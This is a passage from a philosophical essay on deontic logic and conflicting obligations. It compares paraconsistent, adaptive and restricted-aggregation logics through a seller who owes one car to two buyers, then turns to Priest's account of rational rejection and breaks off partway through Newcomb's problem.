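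Beirlaen and Straßer set out the mechanism for a related logic that they build on LP. In LP the two notes about the tool do not yield O*h*, but they do yield a weaker result: either O*h* holds, or it is permitted that *p* and ¬*p*. The adaptive logic lets the lawyer assume that the strange alternative is false, provided that he records the assumption. Leaving out their symbols for agents, a proof runs like this:

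1. O¬*p* (premise)
2. O(*p* or *h*) (premise)
3. O*h* (from 1 and 2, assuming that "*p* and ¬*p*" is not permitted)
4. *p* is permitted (a new premise, from a later note)
5. "*p* and ¬*p*" is permitted (from 1 and 4)

Line 5 contradicts the assumption behind line 3, so the lawyer marks line 3 and stops relying on it. Without the later note, line 3 would stand, because the conflict over the car produces an inconsistency only about the car. Later steps can add or remove marks, but a conclusion counts as finally derived only if, whenever further steps cause it to be marked, additional steps can remove the mark.

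Sometimes we can tell that the premises conflict but not exactly where. Suppose Cal's notes require return by post or by hand, and also by courier or by hand. A third note forbids both post and courier, but a fourth permits the seller to use one or the other. The last two notes clash, but it is unclear whether the problem is the ban on post or the ban on courier. Under a cautious strategy, which adaptive logicians call reliability, both bans are suspect, so it does not follow that she ought to return the tool by hand. Under a bolder one, minimal abnormality, only one ban is assumed to be at fault. Whichever it is, the other still applies, so it follows that she ought to return the tool by hand. The bolder strategy seems better here, since returning the tool by hand would satisfy every note.

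Unlike Priest's approach, this logic keeps the rule that what is obligatory is permitted. The seller's O*a* and O¬*a* therefore lead to O*a* and ¬O*a*, a contradiction that Priest thinks a conflict should not produce. Beirlaen and Straßer note this difference and describe a variant without the rule. When the premises contain no conflict, their adaptive logics give the same results as the classical deontic logic they build on.

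### Dropping aggregation

Some logicians keep classical logic and change the rules for O. Goble's logic P drops aggregation and keeps inheritance. One interpretation uses several standards, each with its own set of best worlds. O*a* is true if at least one standard has *a* true in all its best worlds. The car goes to Ann by the standard of her contract and to Ben by the standard of his. Neither standard requires both deliveries, so P does not give the seller a duty to deliver the car to both.

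P is also too weak to imply that the seller ought to return the tool by hand, because Cal's two notes could express different standards, which P never combines. If he had written both requests in one sentence, she would have the single duty O((*p* or *h*) and ¬*p*), and inheritance would yield O*h*. Her duty therefore depends, oddly, on how many notes he wrote.

P also cannot accommodate Priest's example of a contractor who must square the circle. Because P is classical and keeps inheritance in full, a single duty to do the impossible would make every act obligatory. Goble therefore has to retain "ought implies can" in this system, whether or not a court would enforce the contract.

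It does not help enough to aggregate two duties only when the agent can meet them together. This obvious compromise would combine Cal's notes and leave the two deliveries apart, but inheritance can first derive a compatible duty from a conflicting one. O*a* gives O(*a* or *s*). The seller can keep the car from Ann and make "*a* or *s*" true by shooting both buyers. The rule therefore allows O(¬*a* and (*a* or *s*)), and inheritance gives O*s*. One conflict has made every possible act obligatory, which is hardly better than making all acts obligatory, even impossible ones.

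In *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte restrict aggregation in a way that depends on the whole set of premises. They start from Goble's two-operator version of P, in which one operator expresses a duty by some standard and the other a duty by every standard. Their adaptive logic treats a duty by some standard as a duty by every standard unless the premises prevent it, and duties by every standard aggregate. Smith's duties about military service do not conflict, so the logic gives him a duty to perform alternative service. The same reasoning applies to Cal's notes.

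Horty gives an example that seems to count against deriving so many obligations. A man ought to visit his own parents and notify them, and he ought to visit his wife's parents and notify them, but he cannot visit both. Horty says he need not notify both couples, but the adaptive logic derives a duty to do so when the example is formalized in the obvious way. Meheus and colleagues attribute this to the formalization. The man ought to notify a couple only if he visits them, and "visit and notify" omits that condition. They contrast this with a parent whose son and daughter marry on the same day in different parts of the country. The parent cannot attend both weddings but can still buy both presents, and presumably should.

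This answer is reasonable, but it requires someone to understand the duties before writing them down. If each of the seller's contracts requires delivery and an invoice, the lawyer has to decide, without help from the logic, whether the invoice is a separate duty or depends on the delivery.

### Restricting inheritance

If classical logic is kept inside O, every derivation of O*s* from the seller's two contracts uses inheritance, so Goble also tries restricting that rule. In his DPM logics, O*a* gives O*b* only when *a* entails *b* and the premises establish that *a* is permitted, meaning that there is no duty to do the opposite. A conflicting duty therefore has no further consequences of its own.

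The restriction is severe. Suppose the seller ought to clean the tool and return it. In a DPM logic, it does not follow that she ought to return it unless her papers also permit her to do both. In Goble's example, a party guest, Jones, ought to tell a joke and sing a song, and it surely follows that Jones ought to tell a joke.

Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, complain that the user must add these permissions by hand. Working out which ones are safe to add is the kind of reasoning people want a logic for. If the lawyer declares an act permitted without noticing that the premises imply a duty not to do it, he contradicts himself, and because the logic is classical, every statement then follows.

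Some versions of DPM allow full aggregation, and others also restrict aggregation. With full aggregation, the seller has a duty to deliver to both buyers, and "ought implies can" fails. A restricted version can keep that principle. In the version Strasser and colleagues favour, two duties combine only when each is explicitly permitted. The duties from Ann's and Ben's contracts do not combine, because the premises do not establish that both deliveries are free of conflict.

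All these versions are good at keeping a conflict from affecting unrelated acts. Some logics avoid making every act obligatory but still imply that, for each act, the agent has either a duty to do it or a duty to refrain from it. A conflict over a car would then give the seller either a duty to wear a hat on Friday or a duty not to. Strasser and colleagues prove that the DPM logics avoid this consequence, even when the premises also contain an undisputed duty such as the one to Cal.

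The paper's own adaptive version supplies the permissions itself. It treats a duty as free of conflict unless the premises show otherwise, and it matches standard deontic logic whenever the premises are consistent in that logic. It can therefore derive "she ought to return the tool" from "she ought to clean the tool and return it" without further input from the lawyer.

### Declaring a statement consistent

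*On Paraconsistent Deontic Logic* (1986), by Newton da Costa and Walter Carnielli, presents an early paraconsistent deontic logic. It extends da Costa's calculus C₁, in which "not both *p* and ¬*p*" expresses that *p* behaves consistently. In LP, the same formula is a logical truth, so it carries no information about whether *p* behaves consistently.

In C₁, *h* follows from "*p* or *h*", ¬*p* and the statement that *p* is consistent. The same inference is valid inside O in the deontic system. If the lawyer adds, as a premise under O, that "she uses the post" behaves consistently, he can conclude that she ought to return the tool by hand. Aggregation and inheritance hold throughout. The seller therefore has a duty to deliver to both buyers, but this conflict does not make everything obligatory unless we add the premise that *a* is consistent.

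Later systems use a separate symbol for consistency. They have the same advantage, which is that the assumption that restores disjunctive syllogism is explicit, so a critic can challenge it. Their disadvantage is similar to DPM's, since somebody has to decide what to declare consistent. If the lawyer declares *a* consistent, explosion returns.

### The seller's duties in each logic

The table applies each of these logics to the seller's two contracts for one car and Cal's first two notes. "No" means the duty does not follow from these facts.

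| Logic | Deliver to Ann? | Deliver to both buyers? | Return the tool by hand? | Do an arbitrary act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Priest's semantics, with LP | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minimally inconsistent LP, applied inside O | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adaptive logic built on LP | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goble's P | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adaptive version of P | Yes, by some standard | No | Yes | No |
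| DPM with full aggregation | Yes | Yes | Only with added permissions | No |
| DPM with restricted aggregation | Yes | No | Only with added permissions | No |
| Da Costa and Carnielli's system | Yes | Yes | Only if *p* is declared consistent | No |

The adaptive logics and minimally inconsistent LP work best for the lawyer's work on Cal's tool. They give the right answer without further premises, and that answer no longer follows if a real conflict about the tool turns up. The choice between them depends largely on whether one accepts a duty to deliver the car to both buyers. A court might accept it, since each buyer could sue, but someone who wants O to apply only to what a person can do will prefer the adaptive version of P.

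Each of the logics makes delivery to Ann and delivery to Ben obligatory in the same way, so none of them settles which buyer should get the delivery. A more sophisticated logic of the same kind would not help, because the seller's duties stay the same if Ann and Ben change places, and rules of inference do not depend on names. Any derivation that favoured Ann could therefore be rewritten to favour Ben. Reasoning from the largest sets of norms that the seller can meet together does not help either, because one such set contains Ann's contract and another contains Ben's.

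Suppose Ann needed the car to reach a hospital and Ben wanted it for a race. The formulas would still be O*a* and O*b*, because O doesn't represent how much depends on a duty. *Deontic Reasoning Based On Inconsistency Measures* (Arieli, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) does bring numbers into deontic logic, but they measure the amount of conflict in a system of norms. Two contracts of the same form should contribute equally to such a measure, however much Ann needs the car.

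Logics that favour one norm over another, such as prioritised default logic, take the ranking as an extra input. *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts* leaves a conflict unresolved unless a codified hierarchy can compare the sources of the conflicting norms. Such a hierarchy might place a statute above a private contract, but it would not rank the seller's two obligations, because both come from private contracts signed on the same Monday at the same price.

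## What guidance is left before any duty is ranked

The largest sets of norms that the seller can meet together do not settle which buyer to choose, but in every set Cal gets his tool back and somebody gets the car. This gives the seller some guidance, and whether it is enough depends on how much guidance people can reasonably expect from norms.

### What it means to guide action

Norms guide an agent most when they single out one act, less when they only narrow her options, and least when they only let people judge her act afterwards. The seller's promise to Cal singles out one act, returning the tool. Under Priest's default test, the two sale contracts let a court judge what she did on Friday, but they do not determine which delivery she should make.

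In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McConnell reports the objection that a theory which allows moral dilemmas fails to guide action. By the standard he describes, a theory guides action properly if it sorts the agent's options into forbidden, permissible and obligatory. A theory with dilemmas fails this standard because it recommends acts the agent cannot do together. A theory can also fail by recommending nothing, which Thomas Hill calls a gap. People want moral theories largely for guidance, so either failure looks serious.

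McConnell had earlier given the objection a practical form. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Isabella, a nun, can save her brother from execution only by sleeping with the man who condemned him. Suppose she asks a friend for advice, and the friend thinks she faces a genuine dilemma. The friend can only reply that she ought to save her brother and ought to keep her vow, which she already knows. McConnell argues that asking for advice in her position is sensible, and that it would not be unless there were one thing she really ought to do.

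Someone who believes in dilemmas can answer that Isabella doesn't know whether she is in one, and her friend might notice a reason she has missed. McConnell replies that no test separates genuine dilemmas from apparent ones. He argues that if it is always sensible to ask, people must treat every conflict as merely apparent, and nobody has grounds for believing in genuine ones. That conclusion seems too strong, because people can have good evidence without being certain. The seller's lawyer has read both contracts, which have the same date, price and terms, so he has good evidence that no hidden reason favours Ann.

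McConnell also weakens the objection himself. When believers in dilemmas challenge him to say what someone like Isabella ought to do, he answers that he doesn't have to know. He argues that a historian may have some evidence for each of two incompatible hypotheses, and this does not show that neither is correct. He adds that he never intended his view to comfort people who face a conflict. That is a fair defence, but since he believes there is a right answer and cannot say what it is, Isabella may get no more practical help from him than from her friend.

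No theory has to name a single act every time. *Damned If You Do, Damned If You Don't* (Monkman 2018) points out that utilitarians are indifferent between two acts of equal utility. A donor who can afford to support only one of several good charities may likewise pick any of them without doing wrong. But this only partly answers the objection, because the seller breaks a contract whichever buyer she picks. If her norms forbid all her options, they have not even narrowed them. She needs at least some way to tell that delivering the car to one buyer is better than driving it into a river.

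### What the largest sets have in common

The disjunctive account provides one. John Horty has worked it out in detail, and in the handbook of Gabbay and colleagues, Goble lists David Brink (1994) among the philosophers who give the same kind of answer. It has three steps:

1. List the norms that apply to the agent.
2. Form every set of these norms that she can meet together and to which she cannot add another norm from the list.
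3. Keep whatever follows from all of these sets.

The seller's list contains Ann's contract, Ben's contract and the promise to Cal. She can keep the promise along with either contract, but she cannot meet both contracts. This gives two sets of duties, each containing the promise and one contract. Both sets require her to return the tool. One requires her to deliver the car to Ann (*a*) and the other to Ben (*b*), so "*a* or *b*" follows from each. She therefore still has a duty to deliver the car to Ann or Ben, and a duty to return the tool.

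The effect is easiest to see from the norms that she would break under each option.

| What the seller does on Friday | Norms she breaks |
|---|---|
| Delivers to Ann and returns the tool | Ben's contract |
| Delivers to Ben and returns the tool | Ann's contract |
| Keeps the car and returns the tool | Ann's contract and Ben's contract |
| Delivers to Ann and keeps the tool | Ben's contract and the promise to Cal |

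The account excludes the last two options because in each case she could break fewer norms without breaking any new one. It assumes that breaking both contracts is worse than breaking only one, a modest assumption that does not follow from the operator O. It does not rank Ann's contract above Ben's, or either above the promise to Cal.

The number of breaches also doesn't matter on this account. Suppose the seller had also promised Ben's brother that Ben would get the car. Delivering to Ann would then break two norms and delivering to Ben only one, but both options would remain open, because neither list of breaches contains the other. Preferring Ben because that breaks fewer norms would already be a way of weighing them.

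Goble uses a case from Ruth Barcan Marcus to show why some such account is necessary. An agent can save either of two twins but not both. If the agent has no duty to save the first twin and none to save the second, Goble says, the agent might as well go home and watch television. The duty to save one or the other rules this out.

For two norms, the account amounts to joining them with "or", but with more norms it can require more. In another of Goble's examples, Brown has equally important missions in Amsterdam, Berlin and Copenhagen, and has time for any two but not all three. Joining the missions with "or" would require him to visit at least one city. The account requires him to visit at least two, because the largest sets of missions he can complete each contain two.

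If we replace "all" with "some" in the third step, the seller has a duty to deliver to Ann and a duty to deliver to Ben, because each follows from one of the sets. Goble traces this version, which allows conflicts, to Bas van Fraassen (1973). Philosophers who deny that there are dilemmas use the version with "all" to replace the conflicting duties. But the two versions are compatible, so the seller's lawyer can use "some" to describe the duties that bind her client and "all" to describe what her client can still do about them.

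### Why this is more than adding an "or"

Inheritance already gives O(*a* or *b*) from O*a*, so the duty to deliver to Ann or Ben may seem to be nothing new. But as in Ross's paradox, inheritance also gives O(*a* or *s*) for any *s*, even shooting both buyers. If inheritance were her only reason for accepting "*a* or *b*", it would not show her that Ben's contract is relevant.

The disjunctive account keeps "*a* or *b*" because it follows both from the set with Ann's contract and from the set with Ben's. It drops "*a* or *s*" because that follows only from the first set. The seller can satisfy the second set by delivering to Ben and returning the tool, without delivering to Ann or shooting anyone.

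This works only if the list contains just the norms the parties made, without the further duties that inheritance derives from them. Ann's contract implies that Ben does not get the car, and also that either Ann gets the car or the seller shoots both buyers. Ben's contract implies that Ann does not get the car. If the lawyer added these three consequences to the list as separate duties, the seller could meet all three by keeping the car and shooting both buyers. At least one of the largest sets would then contain all three and exclude both deliveries, so the duty to deliver to Ann or Ben would disappear. Goble therefore takes the original list as given and does not add consequences to it.

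The result can also depend on how finely one describes the norms. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard in a Nazi concentration camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will die, and both will die if she refuses. If the only norms are to save the first child and to save the second, the account implies that she has a duty to save one of them. But suppose the list also contains a norm against condemning the first child and a norm against condemning the second. Sophie obeys both of these by refusing to choose. She cannot add a duty to save either child, because she can save one only by condemning the other. Refusal therefore fits one of the largest sets, and the account no longer rules it out, even though both children die.

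According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers find the disjunctive answer more plausible when several acts are obligatory than when every available act is forbidden. Sophie's case may help explain why. We can conclude that she must save one child only if we hold that saving a life matters more than refusing to take part in the guard's choice, and the account contains no such comparison.

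### When nothing is excluded

The account gives the least guidance when two norms directly contradict each other. Suppose that instead of buying the car, Ben pays the seller to promise that Ann will not get it. The seller's norms are now *a*, ¬*a* and *c*. One of the largest sets contains *a* and *c*, and the other contains ¬*a* and *c*. She still has to return the tool, but the only duty concerning the car that the sets agree on is "*a* or ¬*a*", which she will fulfil whatever she does.

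With the two sales, keeping the car was worse than either delivery because it broke both contracts instead of one. With only Ben's promise against Ann's contract, keeping the car meets one of the two norms, so the account cannot exclude it. If Ben had both bought the car and insisted on the clause against Ann, the account would again exclude keeping it, because the seller could deliver it to Ben and meet both his contract and the clause.

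This is also why it matters to start from the original norms. By inheritance, Ben's purchase gives O¬*a*, so the two sales also conflict directly. If the lawyer wrote down only O*a* and O¬*a*, he would lose the information that Ben was supposed to get the car, and so the reason for delivering it to somebody.

### Whether either act is permitted

The seller both ought to deliver to Ann and ought not to, which raises the question of whether she may deliver. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins describe three answers for a direct conflict that no rule resolves: both acts are permitted, neither is, or the law leaves a gap.

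The answer can matter even if nobody wants to punish the seller, because other norms may depend on it. Suppose her insurance covers any delivery the law permits. She delivers to Ann, the car is damaged on the way, and the insurer refuses to pay. A judge must then decide whether the law permitted the delivery. Governatori and Mullins reject the third answer because a judge generally cannot refuse to decide such a question. They reject the second because they assume that the obligations in a legal system are consistent, and because real legal systems have principles for resolving conflicts. The last reason is odd, since no such principle applies in this case.

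The remaining answer is that both acts are permitted. They argue for it by treating each norm as an exception to the other. It would be strange for the seller to have a duty to deliver the car but no permission to do so, so Ann's contract permits delivery. By the same reasoning, the promise to Ben permits withholding the car. They count these as strong permissions, meaning that some norm expressly allows the act, whereas a weak permission is only the absence of a prohibition. In their tax example, someone who has not lived in Italy long enough to owe tax there has a weak permission not to pay, while a treaty can give a strong one. An insurance policy could depend on either kind.

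The drawback of their answer is that both duties disappear. In their logic O*a* and O¬*a* cannot hold together, so a cautious reasoner who finds no way to resolve the conflict derives neither. Yet they keep both duties when the conflict is between rival acts. They cite an English case, *J Lauritzen A.S. v Wijsmuller B.V.* (1990), in which a company had planned to use two ships for two contracts. One ship sank, and the other could not serve both contracts. They report that the court still held the company in breach of the contract it did not perform and ordered it to pay damages, so they conclude that both contracts remained binding.

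If this is right, a seller who sells her car to both Ann and Ben has two duties, while a seller who sells it to Ann and is paid by Ben to promise that Ann won't get it has none. It is hard to see why a court would treat these cases so differently. In both, the seller took money from two people and can satisfy only one of them, and under the default test either could sue.

If someone keeps both duties, as Priest does, adding a permission for either act would turn the conflict into a contradiction, and nothing in the two contracts supports that. It seems better to say that neither act is permitted and that the seller will do something forbidden whatever happens.

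Neither answer helps her choose, because delivering and withholding have the same status in both. The second could also mislead her, since if all her options are forbidden, she might conclude that she may as well destroy the car. That would be a mistake in the case of the two sales. On the disjunctive account, she may, in a weaker sense of "may", do only what fits at least one of the largest sets of norms. She may therefore deliver to Ann or to Ben, but may not destroy the car. This weaker permission gives her no defence if Ben sues, and it doesn't contradict her duty to him, because it concerns only which options remain reasonable once she cannot meet every duty.

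### Preventing the conflict

Marcus proposed another kind of guidance in 1980, a second-order principle that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions to minimise conflicts of obligation. It is second-order because it concerns how people should manage their other duties and does not favour either side of a conflict.

Marcus's principle fits her view that rules are consistent if people could obey them all in some possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the existence of such a world is no comfort to an agent whose duties conflict. A defence lawyer, for example, must keep her client's secrets but must also tell the court if he commits perjury. It doesn't help her that these duties would never conflict in a world where clients are honest. Marcus's principle makes such a world somewhat relevant in practice, since people can try to make their own circumstances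 more like it.

For the seller, this would have meant not signing the second contract on Monday. But she still has until Friday to ask Ben to release her or offer Ann a different car. Goble distinguishes this kind of escape from resolving a conflict. If Ada resigns from her committee, she no longer has a duty to attend the meeting and can take her son to the circus. She has removed one duty without finding out which was more important. John Holbo suggests a similar use for the principles of deontic logic. He thinks they hold only in ideal worlds but can prompt people in the real one to look for a permissible option, even though there may not be one.

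Conflicts that the agent caused, however, are an easy test for a moral theory, and most theorists worry about other conflicts. Alan Donagan, for example, holds that conflicts of the agent's own making reveal no deep flaw in a theory, because we can expect things to go wrong when people do wrong.

The principle helps with some other conflicts more than others. Suppose the seller's agent sold the car to Ben while the seller was selling it to Ann. The seller did nothing wrong, but she could have told the agent to check with her before signing. The lawyer cannot make her client honest, but she can warn him in advance what she will have to tell the court. The owner who must change his registration plates on 1 January and may not work on Sundays can do very little, short of giving up his car. The part of the principle about institutions is more useful in his case, because the legislature can move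 the date, but this helps him only if the law is changed before the next 1 January that falls on a Sunday.

Nobody could have followed the advice to prevent some conflicts. The surgeon did not cause the twins to share a heart, and he could not sensibly have arranged his life to prevent the conflict. He could have avoided the choice by not becoming a surgeon, but then someone else would have faced it, or both children would have died. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, could not have prevented the war.

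People should also go only so far to avoid conflicts. McConnell observes that most people are friends, citizens, workers and spouses at the same time, and that duties from these roles are very likely to clash. A hermit who makes no promises has fewer conflicts than Ada, but that would be a strange reason to recommend his life to her. Marcus's principle is therefore most plausible as one consideration among several. Ada has to decide whether her place on the committee is worth an occasional missed circus, which requires comparing the two.

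A person who should have avoided a conflict still has to act once she is in it. Hill argues that morality requires people to decide conscientiously at each new moment, whatever they did before. If neither buyer has released the seller by Friday morning, she has missed her chance to follow Marcus's principle in this sale, but she still has to decide what to do with one car and two buyers.

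## Priest on rational rejection, and the step from belief to intention

The seller's choice on Friday would be easier if she could refuse to believe in one of her duties. Priest's theory of belief might seem to let her do this. A dialetheist can't rule out a claim by asserting its negation, since both may be true, so Priest relies on a separate attitude, rejection, and explains when it is rational to adopt it. He developed the theory for beliefs and later applied part of it to choices.

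### Accepting, rejecting and doing neither

*In Contradiction* defines accepting a claim as believing it and behaving accordingly, for example by stating it or arguing from it. Rejecting a claim is positively refusing to believe it. A person who does neither is agnostic. Priest's example is a statistician who begins agnostic about several hypotheses. After some tests he rejects a few, and he may eventually accept one of the others.

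Priest holds that nobody can accept and reject the same claim, because the behaviour that goes with doing something and the behaviour that goes with refusing to do it cannot occur together. But a person can accept both a claim and its negation. Priest believes that the set of all sets that are not members of themselves both is and is not a member of itself. He found this hard to believe at first, and he compares it to the difficulty people had in the early seventeenth century in believing that the earth moves.

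Rejecting *a* also differs from accepting ¬*a*. An intuitionist, who counts a mathematical statement as true only if it has a proof, rejects "*a* or ¬*a*" when nobody has proved either *a* or ¬*a*. But she does not accept the negation of "*a* or ¬*a*", because it implies a contradiction. Conversely, a dialetheist can accept ¬*a* without rejecting *a*. If she suspects that *a* is also true, she should stay agnostic about *a* until she has ruled out its truth.

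### Why a dialetheist needs rejection in order to disagree

Suppose Cal claims that the seller ought to shoot both buyers (O*s*), and the lawyer answers that the seller has no such duty (¬O*s*). If Cal is a dialetheist, he can agree with the lawyer and still believe O*s*. The lawyer might add that O*s* is false and not true, or that O*s* behaves consistently, but Cal can accept these statements too. Priest concedes that no statement forces a claim to be consistent, because the statement may itself be both true and false. He points out that classical logicians have no such statement either. To disagree with Cal, the lawyer has to reject O*s* and make clear that he is rejecting it.

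The same need arises in an argument from Priest's later book, *Doubt Truth to Be a Liar*. If a contradiction about the observable world were true, people should be able to observe that it was, and they do not. Hartry Field notes in his review that for this to count against such contradictions, we must be able to rule out accepting that anyone observes one. Accepting that nobody does is not enough, because it might also be true that somebody does.

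Priest also uses rejection to answer an objection he finds in Karl Popper. The objection is that if contradictions are acceptable, nobody ever has to give up a belief, because a person can accept any evidence against it and keep the belief too. Priest replies that a critic only has to show that the belief implies something people have good reason to reject. An implication such as "People turn into frogs when tapped on the shoulder" works as well as a contradiction. Consistency was a weak constraint anyway, since even absurd beliefs, such as the belief that one is a poached egg, can be consistent.

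### What counts as a reason to reject a claim

A person has good reason to reject a claim if it implies something she already has good reason to reject, or if the evidence disconfirms it. A low statistical probability is enough if she knows nothing else about the claim. She can also have good reason to reject a theory because a rival is simpler or has passed harder tests. These reasons don't necessarily support the claim's negation, and Priest observes that whole theories don't have negations.

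Most contradictions fail these standards. Some fail because one half does. For example, there is no evidence that the seller shot anybody, so the lawyer can reject "she shot them and she did not shoot them". Others fail because true contradictions are rare. Priest invites readers to count how many of the statements they have met in the last few days might be both true and false. He also argues from the success of disjunctive syllogism. This inference can fail only where a statement is both true and false, so people who use it would keep making mistakes if such statements were common. So when we know nothing special about a contradiction, we should give it a low probability and reject it.

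Priest adjusts probability theory to allow for exceptions. His version implies that

Pr(*a*) + Pr(¬*a*) = 1 + Pr(*a* and ¬*a*).

In the classical theory the last term is always zero. Suppose Cal has his tool back, and the lawyer gives a probability of 0.95 to ¬*p* (the tool did not come by post) and 0.01 to "*p* and ¬*p*". Then *p* has a probability of 0.06, and the lawyer can reject it. But if "*a* and ¬*a*" has a probability of 0.9, *a* and ¬*a* can each have a probability of 0.95, and the strong evidence for ¬*a* is no reason to reject *a*.

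This gives Priest a way to use disjunctive syllogism, which is invalid in LP. He relies on what he calls Principle R: if it is rational to accept a disjunction and to reject one half of it, it is rational to accept the other half. Suppose the tool came back by post or by hand (*p* or *h*), and it did not come by post. In LP it follows that either "*p* and ¬*p*" is true or *h* is. The lawyer rejects the contradiction and accepts *h*. Priest cheerfully admits that this is arguing invalidly, and compares it to inductive reasoning, which is also invalid and often sensible. The risk is small, because

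Pr(*h*) ≥ Pr(premises) − Pr(*p* and ¬*p*).

With 0.95 for the two premises together and 0.01 for the contradiction, *h* has a probability of at least 0.94.

Sometimes there is good evidence for a theory but good reason to reject one of its consequences. Priest compares this to a card game in which a dealer believed to be honest deals himself a perfect hand at a crucial moment. Either he cheated or something very unlikely happened, and one has to develop both hypotheses to see which does better. Priest offers no algorithm for this, and thinks the wish for one is nostalgia for a certainty that science never had.

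### Whether rejection is left unexplained

A sympathetic critic, Peña, in *Graham Priest's 'Dialectheism'*, agrees that a reason for ¬*a* is not the same as a reason against *a*. But Peña thinks Priest cannot explain what a reason against a belief is, because the explanation is circular. A reason against a belief is a reason to reject it, and rejection is the attitude that such reasons are reasons for. The language also contains no sentence that a person could assert to express a rejection. Peña also complains that Priest recognises no degrees of being against something.

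The complaint about degrees seems overstated, since Priest ties acceptance to high probability and counts low probability as a ground for rejection, and probabilities come in degrees. He does not define rejection, but he gives examples of reasons against a claim and describes rejection as a refusal, which people can recognise in behaviour. He does not define acceptance either, and few of his opponents could define it.

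Peña is right that Priest has no sentence that expresses denial. Priest can reply that he doesn't need one, because denial is a speech act, like asking or promising. But a speech act can't be part of a longer sentence. Suppose a clause in Ann's contract reads, "If the seller has no duty to Ben, she must pay for his taxi." A denial can't replace the negation in this clause. If the seller both had and lacked a duty to Ben, she would owe him the fare, even if the parties wanted the clause to apply only when she had no duty at all. A dialetheist lawyer who can reject a claim still can't use denial to make a contract's conditions depend on whether the claim deserves rejection.

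### Smiley's defence of the classical view

In *Can Contradictions Be True?*, Smiley and Priest (1993) disagree about whether rejecting a claim *a* is equivalent to accepting ¬*a*. Timothy Smiley, a logician, defends the classical view that it is, meaning that anyone who does one is rationally committed to the other. On this view, a statistician can still reject a hypothesis without considering its negation. Smiley thinks the intuitionist rejects "*a* or ¬*a*" as unwarranted, whereas the classical view concerns rejecting a claim as untrue.

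Smiley then uses Principle R against Priest. Since Priest accepts every statement of the form "*a* or ¬*a*", he is committed by the principle to ¬*a* whenever he rationally rejects *a*. That is half of the classical equivalence, and Smiley thinks Priest has to explain why he refuses the other half. Priest accepts the first half because he thinks every statement is true or false, but he finds the demand strange, since someone who believes that all cows are animals does not have to explain why he doubts that all animals are cows.

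Priest's counterexample to the other half is an author who has good evidence for everything in her book. He concludes that she should accept *k*, the conjunction of all its claims, and also ¬*k*, because every factual book so far has contained mistakes. If so, accepting ¬*k* does not commit her to rejecting *k*. But if a book makes 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that they are all true is about 0.05. By Priest's own standards, this seems a good reason to reject *k*. He replies that a book is a unified whole and that readers may argue from several of its claims together. This is true, but they seldom argue from all 300.

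Smiley next argues from the aims of acceptance and rejection. Priest holds that acceptance aims at truth. If rejection aims at untruth, and nobody can accept and reject the same claim, it seems that no claim can be both true and untrue. Priest replies that incompatible acts can have compatible aims, or even the same aim. For example, a country may seek peace by arming heavily or by disarming completely. Priest also denies that rejection aims simply at untruth. He thinks one should reject a claim if it seems untrue and does not also seem true.

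Priest insists that the argument must be about attitudes, because speech acts do not exclude each other in this way. A man on the phone can deny that he went to a nightclub last night while winking at a friend in the room to assert that he did.

### When one ought to accept a claim and also reject it

Priest uses λ to name the sentence "This sentence is untrue". If λ is true, it is untrue, and if it is untrue, it describes itself correctly, so it is true. Priest believes that it is both true and untrue. If Smiley is right after all that people ought to reject whatever is untrue, what should somebody who understands λ do?

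In 1987 Priest thought that conflicts between reasons to accept a claim and reasons to reject it always had an answer. A person who found apparently good reasons for both had to choose one or remain agnostic. By 1993 he was less sure. Having argued that people can have legal obligations they cannot meet, he suggested that rationality might make similar demands. On this view, a person ought to accept λ and ought to reject it but cannot do both, and Priest's advice to her is "C'est la vie."

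This would be a conflict between rival acts, like the two sales. Agnosticism would correspond to keeping the car, because an agnostic neither accepts λ nor rejects it and so fails in both duties. The conflict is not a contradiction and does not require λ to be one, but it does require Priest's view that "ought" does not imply "can".

It also threatens a new kind of explosion. Let *s* again be the statement that the seller shoots both buyers:

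1. It is rational to accept λ.
2. It is rational to accept "λ or *s*" (from 1).
3. It is rational to reject λ.
4. It is rational to accept *s* (from 2 and 3, by Principle R).

Smiley had given a similar argument using a sentence that says it can be disproved. Priest answered that Smiley needed a proof that nothing can be both provable and disprovable. The closest thing to such a proof was Priest's own 1987 argument that rational acceptance and rejection are incompatible, which he now had doubts about. He admitted that if there are rational dilemmas, Principle R must be given up, although in 1987 he had said it could be kept even then. He thought he could do without it, partly because he had come to prefer minimally inconsistent LP as an account of when classical reasoning is safe.

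It is not clear that λ is a dilemma. A probability cannot be both high and low, so if people should accept what is very probable and reject what is very improbable, they never have to accept and reject the same claim. For λ to be a dilemma, there must be some other reason to reject it. The obvious reason is that it is untrue, but Priest had just denied that this is enough when a claim also seems true.

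He has nevertheless kept returning to the idea. He defended it in "Rational Dilemmas" (2002), and that paper and the reply to Smiley became the basis of chapter 6 of *Doubt Truth to Be a Liar*. His Polish paper *Odrzucanie* (2006) also goes from rejection and untruth to examples of rational dilemmas. His chapter "Rational Dilemmas and their Place in the Bigger Picture" opens *Epistemic Dilemmas* (2022), a collection edited by McCain, Stapleford and Steup.

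Some philosophers with no interest in true contradictions are also willing to accept dilemmas about belief. Hughes (2020), in *Who's Afraid Of Epistemic Dilemmas?*, finds no compelling reason to treat them as a last resort. Priest's rule against multiplying contradictions gives no direct reason to do so either, since a dilemma about belief need not involve a contradiction.

### Newcomb's problem

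"Rational Dilemmas" also uses Newcomb's problem, where the question is what to do. A woman can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. Yesterday somebody predicted her choice. If he predicted she would take only the closed box, he put $1,000,000 in it. Otherwise he left it empty. Suppose his predictions are right nine times out of ten.

One argument compares what she can expect from each choice:

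- Closed box only: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

She should therefore take only the closed box. The other argument is that the money either is or isn't already in the closed box. In either case, both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the closed box alone, so she should take both.

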